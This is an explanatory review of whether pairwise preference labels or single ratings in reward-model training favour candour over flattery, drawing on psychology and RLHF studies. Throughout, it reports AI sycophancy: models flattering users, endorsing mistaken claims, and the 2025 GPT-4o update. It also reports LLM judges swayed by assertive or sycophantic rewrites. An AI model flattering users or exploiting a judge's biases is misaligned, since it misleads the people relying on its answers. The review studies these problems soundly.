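Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an equivalent form, in which an answer with score r has a strength of e^r, and its chance of winning is its share of the two answers' combined strength. An answer three times as strong as the other wins 75% of the time.

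Developers fit the scores by giving the reward model a penalty of −log P for each label, where P is the probability it gave to the answer that the rater picked. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty.

Developers can fit a reward model to absolute ratings without a model of choice, usually by minimising the squared difference between the reward model's score and the rater's. If the reward model predicts 2 for an answer that a rater scored 4, the penalty is (4 − 2)², or 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models both ways in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using labels for the same set of answers.

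### What each format leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 fit a label exactly as well as scores of −50 and −51. A pairwise label therefore doesn't record whether both answers are good or both are terrible. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw scores as absolute measurements. The InstructGPT researchers had to set a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero.

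Losing the common level is often harmless, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer scores highest. The loss matters when a developer wants to know whether even the best answer is good enough to give to a user.

Ratings record how good each answer is but lose small differences between answers. On a five-point scale, a rater may give two answers a 3 and still prefer one of them. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Ratings also depend on how strict the rater is, but this strictness cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

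*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the basic formula used with pairwise labels can't represent ties, where raters find the answers indistinguishable. The InstructGPT researchers encouraged labellers to record ties but dropped them from training.

Neither format allows an answer's value to depend on whether people see it alone or beside another answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model, including that a single score captures the value of each answer and that only the difference in scores matters. If comparing answers changes how much weight people give to honesty, a reward model trained on pairs will learn the weights people use when they compare, even though users mostly read the language model's answers one at a time.

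### How joint is a labelling task?

Many labelling protocols fall between joint and separate evaluation. Some replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to evaluate answers. *UltraFeedback* (2023) and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describe two such protocols for producing training data. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM judges to measure how well language models' answers fit a written list of values.

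| Protocol | What the rater or judge sees | What it gives | Evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | One answer | A score from 1 to 5 | Separate |
| Long series of single ratings | One answer, after many others | A score | Mostly separate, but less so over time |
| *UltraFeedback* | Four answers | A score from 1 to 5 for each | Joint, without a choice |
| Wang and colleagues | Two answers | A score from 0 to 4 for each, then a preference | Joint |
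| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | One answer at a time, then all of them | A score from 1 to 7 for each, then a ranking | Separate, then joint |
| Chang and colleagues | One answer at a time, then two together | A written assessment of each, then a choice or a tie | Separate, then joint |

An absolute rating is not always a separate evaluation. The *UltraFeedback* protocol puts four answers in one prompt to make the scores more consistent, so each answer is rated alongside the others. These ratings should resemble pairwise labels if the effect comes from comparing answers, and ratings of single answers if it comes from having to choose.

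A person who rates hundreds of answers in a row gradually learns what a typical answer is like. Hsee and colleagues regarded such a series as partly joint evaluation, because people remember earlier options. The evaluability hypothesis predicts more specifically that attributes which are hard to judge at first will affect later ratings more than early ones. But memory is of limited help when the answers respond to different prompts, because a rater can learn from earlier answers how much praise is usual, but not whether a particular short story deserves it.

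Written descriptions of what each score means could help a judge rate a single answer, much as knowing the range of distortion helped Hsee's shoppers judge a single CD changer. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* receives such descriptions and scores honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following in separate prompts. The developer who combines the four scores decides how much honesty counts, so showing the judge one answer at a time can't change that weight, though it may still make dishonesty harder to detect.

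In *EigenBench*, the judge writes an assessment of each answer alone, then sees both answers and both assessments. Chang and colleagues added the individual assessments because judges often failed to analyse each answer before forming a preference. The judge still compares the answers to choose a label, but its assessments include whatever stood out in each answer on its own. The labels should therefore fall between those of ordinary pairwise and separate evaluation, and closer to separate evaluation if the judge relies heavily on its assessments.

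InstructGPT's labellers also judged each answer before ranking the set. They scored it and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. These questions might matter more than the order of the tasks, since they made labellers think about harm before comparing answers.

### When comparison favours candour

Suppose a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to publishers. One answer is full of praise, and the other says kindly that the opening is slow and the ending doesn't work. A rater who sees only the praise may like it and have little reason to doubt it. Next to the candid answer, the praise looks evasive because it never mentions the opening or the ending.

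The numbers below are invented for illustration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the flattering answer scores 0.9 for appeal and 0.3 for honesty, and the candid answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. The rater's overall score is a weighted average, and comparing the answers side by side changes only the weights. If the rater gives appeal a weight of 0.7 and honesty 0.3 when judging each answer separately, the flattering answer gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

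| Evaluation mode | Weight on appeal | Weight on honesty | Flattering answer | Candid answer | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Separate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 55.0% for flattery |
| Joint | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 52.5% for candour |

Nobody compares the answers in separate evaluation, so the 55.0% is only what the formula would predict from the two ratings. Both probabilities are close to even because the scores run from 0 to 1, and even the largest possible lead, 1, gives only 73%. If raters were more consistent, so that each 0.1 counted as a full unit in the formula, the probabilities would be 88% for flattery and 73% for candour, but the winner in each row would stay the same.

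Even a small majority can affect training, because it determines which answer gets the higher score. A reward model fitted to the separate ratings would steer the language model towards flattery, and one fitted to the pairwise labels would steer it towards candour.

The preference reverses only if comparison raises the weight on honesty above one half, because each answer leads by 0.5 on its better attribute. If comparison raised that weight only from 0.3 to 0.45, the flattering answer would still win, though by less. The theory predicts that comparison will shift weight towards honesty, but not by how much.

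### When comparison favours the insult

Suppose a user asks for help with a faulty spreadsheet. One answer solves the whole problem but calls the user an idiot, and the other is polite but solves only part of it. A rater can recognise the insult without a comparison, but may not realise how incomplete the polite answer is until they see the full solution.

Suppose the insulting answer scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for decency, and the polite one scores 0.4 and 0.8. If separate evaluation gives usefulness a weight of 0.3 and decency 0.7, the polite answer wins by 0.68 to 0.55, and its Bradley-Terry probability of being preferred is 53.2%. If joint evaluation weights the two equally, the insulting answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60, with a probability of 51.2%. With these scores, the insulting answer wins once usefulness has more than about 44% of the weight.

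The early experiment on voting had the same structure, with a criminal conviction in place of the insult and jobs in place of usefulness. The example assumes that comparison makes usefulness easier to judge but doesn't make the insult seem worse. Most people would also say that an insult should count, so evaluability and justifiability together gave no clear prediction for this case earlier.

If both examples are realistic, switching from separate ratings to pairwise labels could make a language model more honest but less polite. An overall ethics score might hardly change, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

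### What each account predicts

The accounts of joint-separate reversals come from studies of shoppers, voters and donors, so applying them to AI labels requires some extrapolation. The table shows which answer each account predicts will do better in pairwise choices than in separate ratings. It covers evaluability, justification, the prominence effect, and the want and should account, which Okada interprets as an effect of reflection.

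| Pair of answers | Reflection | Evaluability | Justification | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering or candid | Candid | Candid, if honesty is harder to judge alone than appeal | Candid | Candid, if raters put honesty first |
| Harmful help or a refusal | Refusal | Harmful help, if the danger is obvious but the quality of the help is not | Whichever the guidelines favour | Refusal, if raters put safety first |
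| Subtly misleading or openly rude | Rude, if thinking exposes the deception | Rude, if comparison exposes the deception | Misleading, because rudeness is an easier fault to point to | Rude, if raters put honesty first and notice the deception |
| Both with the same fault | Fault cancels out | Fault cancels out | Fault cancels out | Fault cancels out |

All four accounts can predict more candour from pairwise labels, so finding it would do little to show which one is right. Comparing users with paid raters would be more informative. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's prompt, and they have little desire to see a stranger's story praised. If the effect comes from a conflict between wanting praise and knowing better, it should be stronger among users who rate answers about their own work. Evaluability predicts no such difference unless users and paid raters differ in how well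 they can judge the work.

For harmful requests, the prediction depends on what raters believe they should do. The InstructGPT researchers told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If raters choose what they can justify under their instructions, comparison should favour harmful help in training and a refusal in the evaluations. The prominence effect predicts the same if raters adopt the instructions' priorities as their own. If comparison instead makes raters consult their own conscience, it should favour the refusal in both cases.

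Asking for reasons should strengthen the effect of justification. Wang and colleagues required raters to explain their preferences in writing, so a difference between preferences and ratings in their data might come partly from having to give a reason. Seeing the answers together could not explain the difference alone, since raters also had both answers when they gave the ratings. The prominence effect still predicts a difference, because it depends on choosing.

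The accounts' predictions differ most for subtle faults. Suppose one answer is misleading in a way that takes some work to notice, and the other is accurate but rude. Suppose also that most raters would consider the deception worse if they noticed it. Comparison may expose the deception because the two answers contradict each other. But a rater who needs a quick reason for their choice can point to the rudeness.

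Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models what happens when raters overlook something important. The gap in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after full consideration, β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a lean towards one answer for some other reason, such as its position. With no such lean, a difference of 2 that gets a tenth of full attention produces a 55% majority. So does a difference of 0.2 that gets full attention. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close", and shows that choices alone can't generally distinguish them.

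Uneven attention can even put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three answers, but raters seldom notice why. They prefer A to B 52% of the time and A to C 52% of the time, but they prefer B to C 62% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. Most raters choose the better answer in every pair. But if each pair gets the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, which puts B (55%) above A (52%). Collecting more labels of the same kind would not correct this.

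In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often construct their preferences on the spot, especially when a judgement involves values. They expect raters' preferences to be more stable when one answer is clearly better. If so, the labelling format should matter most for pairs like the first three in the table, where raters have to weigh an ethical consideration against something else or one ethical fault against another.

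When both answers have the same fault, however, the prediction hardly depends on psychology. If both make the same false claim, the rater will pick the better-written one, and the label will carry no information about the falsehood. Raters who score each answer separately can mark both down if they notice the error. Wang and colleagues let raters mark both answers as invalid but excluded those judgements from the preference data.

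A reward model can still learn that false claims are bad if other pairs compare a false answer with a true one. The danger is greatest for faults that nearly all of a language model's answers share, such as a habit of agreeing with the user, because pairs of its own answers would seldom show raters an answer without the fault. For such faults, absolute ratings should give the moral consideration more weight than pairwise labels do, whichever account of joint-separate reversals is right.

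## What do comparisons of pairwise labels and ratings show?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which the same people, or matched groups, label the same morally loaded AI answers both in pairs and one at a time. The nearest studies either compare the two formats on answers with little moral content or use only one format to measure how much people like flattery. They give little support to the idea that pairwise labels favour candour, and the main experiment with LLM judges suggests the opposite.

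### How often do ratings and choices disagree?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise labels for answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Human raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. Both sets of instructions mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers also used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as an LLM judge for both tasks. They then converted the scores into preferences, so an answer scored 5 counted as preferred to one scored 4.

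| Result for a pair of answers | Human raters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratings and choice agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, choice favours one answer | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings favour one answer, choice is a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Ratings and choice favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and pairwise choices disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format, and the two favoured opposite options much less often. Agreement, at just over 40%, was still poor, because unrelated ratings and choices would have matched on about 33% of pairs, given how often each format produced ties.

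Noise could explain much of the disagreement between ratings and choices. When neither was a tie, they favoured different answers 34% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 pairwise judgements after three days, and 32% of the time they did not favour the same answer again. Some of these changes may have been to "about the same", so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but people evidently change their minds a good deal even when the format stays the same.

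Moral judgements are unstable too. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, and the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers comparing the formats on harmful answers would need to have people repeat each format, or they could mistake this instability for an effect of comparison.

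It is also unclear whether comparing answers led people to favour accuracy or density in the 2023 study. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when they compared answers. That would fit the idea that comparison favours what people think should count. In one of their detailed examples, however, people who compared two answers chose the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down for being dense.

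The format of the final test also mattered. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with a reference model's answers, training on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and training on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers singly, the gains were about 4 and 5 points. Training on choices therefore looked clearly better only when the test also used choices. A developer checking whether pairwise labels have made a model more honest should test it in both formats, because the result could depend on the format in the same way.

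Pairwise labels seem somewhat more consistent from person to person than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two formats on 612 pairs of images that people judged for aesthetic quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.373 for choices and 0.306 for preferences inferred from ratings. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023), whose main example is the toxicity of online content, reports less random error from comparisons than from a majority vote on each item.

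Toxicity is a moral matter, but a person who says which of two posts is more toxic is judging one named attribute. Unlike an overall preference label, the answer doesn't show how much toxicity would count against usefulness or charm. This distinction matters because developers may choose the format according to the criterion. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners who set up LLM judges preferred single assessments when they wanted clarity and control, and pairs when the criteria were nuanced or subjective.

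### Do people like flattery less when they can compare?

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. If side-by-side comparison favours candour, people should judge sycophantic answers favourably when they see them alone and less favourably beside a candid answer.

Sycophantic answers have had mixed results when people evaluate them separately. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic one's. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same assistant, which they used either to discuss policy or to get feedback on their emails. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more sycophantic, and one to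 be less sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions.

People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Yet in another test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. So people did penalise candour in separate ratings, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic.

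In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions, such as how to invest or share money, many of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, people have no strong taste for extra flattery that comparing answers side by side could correct, though comparison might still favour an answer that is more candid than usual.

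*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing both modes. In one of its five studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then rated the support they had received. In another, 500 people talked briefly with three AIs in random order: one that was sycophantic, one that was neutral, and one that challenged their views. They then picked the one they most wanted to continue with.

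Of the 500 people, 273 (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI. The published test statistic implies that the other two AIs received 125 and 102 votes, but doesn't show which received which. So among people who picked either the sycophantic or the neutral AI, about 69% or 73% picked the sycophantic one.

Pairing people at random, as in the four-cell design, makes their separate ratings more comparable to pairwise labels. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the person who had used the sycophantic AI would give the higher rating in about 65% of pairs for emotional support and 70% for recognition of their strengths. For information and practical advice, the figure is 52%, and the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

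Comparison clearly did not reverse the preference for sycophancy, and there's no sign that it weakened that preference. This is only indirect evidence, because wanting to continue a conversation is different from rating the support it gave. People also met the three AIs one after another rather than side by side, and the task may have encouraged them to choose what they wanted. Those who picked the sycophantic AI were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

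Existing datasets of pairwise labels show whether people reward flattery when they see two answers side by side. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three of these datasets. They used a language model to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

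| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, answering as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless because the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, people strongly favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken moral claim, even though they had a second answer to compare. In Community Alignment, people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Either result can occur with pairwise comparison, so who judges, and in what role, may matter more than whether they compare answers.

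This fits the prediction that users and paid raters will judge flattery differently. However, the datasets also differ in their requests and answers. The two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways too. Nobody rated the same answers one at a time, and the flattering ones might have done even better that way.

Comparing answers side by side may also limit some kinds of flattery more than others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing without question. Perhaps people enjoy a gentle tone and don't especially want an adviser to share their assumptions. These datasets can't show whether either preference would change if people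 saw one answer at a time.

### What LLM judges do with irrelevant appeal

The most direct comparisons use LLM judges, because researchers can easily give them the same answers in both formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether appealing but irrelevant features affect judgments in one format more than in the other. They used four open models as judges, two Llama and two Qwen.

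One experiment used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on topics such as writing and mathematics. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded which one the judge favoured. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic, without changing the facts or correcting any errors. They then checked whether the judge now favoured the rewritten answer.

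| Feature added to the losing answer | Verdict flipped, single scores | Verdict flipped, pairwise choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy and complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Sycophantic | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The gap was similar for small and large models. Tripathi and colleagues also showed that a weak model could rise in a ranking based on pairwise choices if someone rewrote its answers to sound more assertive. Its position changed less when the ranking was based on scores given to each answer separately.

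Single scores might resist such tricks only because they are coarse. If a judge scores most decent answers 6 out of 7, a change of tone will rarely move one above another. A second experiment partly supports this explanation. The researchers wrote answers that all followed three formatting instructions, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs, so they were equally good by the judges' only criterion. The judges gave paired answers the same single score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

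Coarseness is only part of the explanation. When one answer broke an instruction, the better answer generally came out ahead in both formats. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. Accuracy with single scores hardly changed, so those scores were precise enough to reflect the fault despite the assertive tone.

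This result counts against the simple prediction that comparison favours what should count. Under the judges' instructions, formatting should count and tone was a distraction, yet tone had more influence in pairwise labels than in ratings. Li and Hsee's theory also predicts the opposite result, because tone is easy to notice and the instructions gave the judges no justification for using it. Evaluability explains the result better, if a confident tone stands out more next to a plain one.

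*The Comparative Trap* (2024) reported a similar weakness. In one test on examples designed to mislead a judge, the judge was 36% accurate when comparing pairs and 52% accurate when scoring options one at a time. Asking the judge to reason before choosing raised pairwise accuracy only to 40%. If comparison worked by encouraging careful thought, one might have expected reasoning to close more of the gap.

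People may not behave in the same way as LLM judges. In the psychological accounts, the effect in people comes from feelings, trade-offs or the need to defend a decision, but an LLM judge that checks formatting has no money at stake and nobody to answer to. Tripathi and colleagues also aimed the flattery in their experiments at the user, not the judge. They used "sycophantic" to mean an exceptionally polite and supportive tone, so they did not test whether comparison exposes a dishonest compliment.

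LLM judges can also agree with one another without agreeing much with people. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested 12 open models on replies that people had written to hateful posts. When comparing replies for coherence, two of the models had an agreement of 0.76 with each other but no more than 0.21 with the human experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

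Alali and colleagues found that preferences inferred from single scores sometimes matched the experts better than direct comparisons did. For one large model's judgements of coherence, the figures were 0.35 for single scores and 0.25 for direct comparisons. But the experts had only rated replies singly, so the researchers inferred the experts' preferences from those ratings, which may favour the single-score format. If experts judge differently when they compare replies, a model that imitated their comparisons perfectly would still be marked wrong on some pairs. The study is valuable because it covered aggressiveness, but it needs pairwise labels from the same experts to show which format is closer to human moral judgement.

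Work on speech suggests that comparing pairs sometimes reveals an existing preference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made recordings louder without changing anything else, then gave them to models that judge speech quality. All five models that could compare recordings favoured the louder version. One of them gave the same recordings identical scores when it rated them one at a time. A preference for loudness may be too small to change a score but still decide a comparison.

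Human listeners also favoured the louder recording in pairs, about 61% of the time, slightly more than the models' 58%. When one recording expressed the same meaning in richer language, the models favoured it 71% of the time. People favoured it only 55% of the time, which is not reliably different from an even split. People gave no single scores in this study, so it doesn't show whether comparison affects them as it affects the models. Single scores did reveal some differences, since most of the models' single scores changed with the speaker's emotion even when the words were the same.

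For moral content, it matters whether comparison creates a bias or reveals one the judge already has. If a judge slightly prefers flattery or honesty, and single scores round that preference away, pairwise labels will still pass it on to the reward model. In that case comparison itself favours neither, and the result depends on which small differences the judge responds to.

### Moral options alone and in sets

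Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, varied the number of moral options. They wrote 1,079 everyday dilemmas with the help of GPT-4o. Each dilemma had six possible actions, based on the six foundations of morality in a theory from moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers asked language models whether they would take a single action, or had them choose among two, three or all six.

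Care and fairness ranked highest when models chose among all six actions, and sanctity and loyalty ranked low. But some results changed with the number of options. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from a set but accepted it comparatively often when it was the only option. Llama-3-70b often chose the authority action from a set but tended to reject it when it was the only option.

Jotautaitė and colleagues describe these results as inconsistent. GPT-4o's answers may be consistent, because someone can find an action acceptable and still think another is better. The boxcar experiments raised the same problem. Llama's answers are odder, but they could also be consistent if the model found every action in the set objectionable and the one involving authority the least bad. To show that comparison changes the weight of a moral concern, the researchers would need ratings of each action both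 alone and in the set.

All six options were also moral ones. Like the human experiments on boxcars and charities, the study therefore shows which moral concern comparison favours, but not whether comparison favours morality over self-interest or charm.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, only asked language models to choose which of two imaginary people was morally better. They used these choices to calculate Elo scores, a method from chess based on wins and losses, for 229 good and bad acts and for 160 people, each described by two acts. Every score therefore comes from pairwise choices, so the study doesn't compare ratings with choices.

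The study is more useful for comparing models with people. Five of its questions compared a person who had done something extremely good and something slightly wrong with one who had done two slightly good things. The 25 human participants were divided, but all ten models favoured the same person in each pair. Developers who replace human raters with LLM judges may therefore miss some of the moral disagreement among people, whichever format they use.

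### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in May that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

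A thumbs-up is a crude absolute rating, which users normally give to a single answer. The episode is therefore what we would expect if people reward what they want when they judge one answer at a time.

But the episode doesn't isolate the effect of evaluation mode. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and OpenAI thought several of these changes may have contributed. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from users who choose to give them, mostly about their own conversations, rather than from paid raters. OpenAI did not say how much its main signal relied on pairwise labels, so the contrast may not have been between ratings and comparisons.

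Chatbot Arena users could compare two answers and still favoured the one that endorsed a mistaken moral claim, so the difference between users and paid raters, rather than comparison itself, is a serious rival explanation. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning users either to rate one answer or to choose between two, then doing the same with paid raters. If comparison restrains flattery, both groups should favour candour more when they see two answers.

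Even a clear result might matter less for the finished model than it seems. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training of three families of language models and finds that it was largely in place before preference training began, after the models had learned from large collections of text and from example answers. Preference training often added little or nothing on most of the tests. Flattering labels therefore can't be the only source of sycophancy, though better labels could still reduce it.

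*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes more sycophancy to preference training, though not to raters' love of praise. The method it studies trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Sycophancy grew with the number of randomly selected pairs and reached its full level at about 75,000. Discarding more than 70% of the dataset left sycophancy unchanged, which suggests that no small group of flattering examples was responsible. The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of the method itself. If so, switching from pairwise labels to absolute ratings could make a model less sycophantic even if raters cared equally about honesty in both formats.
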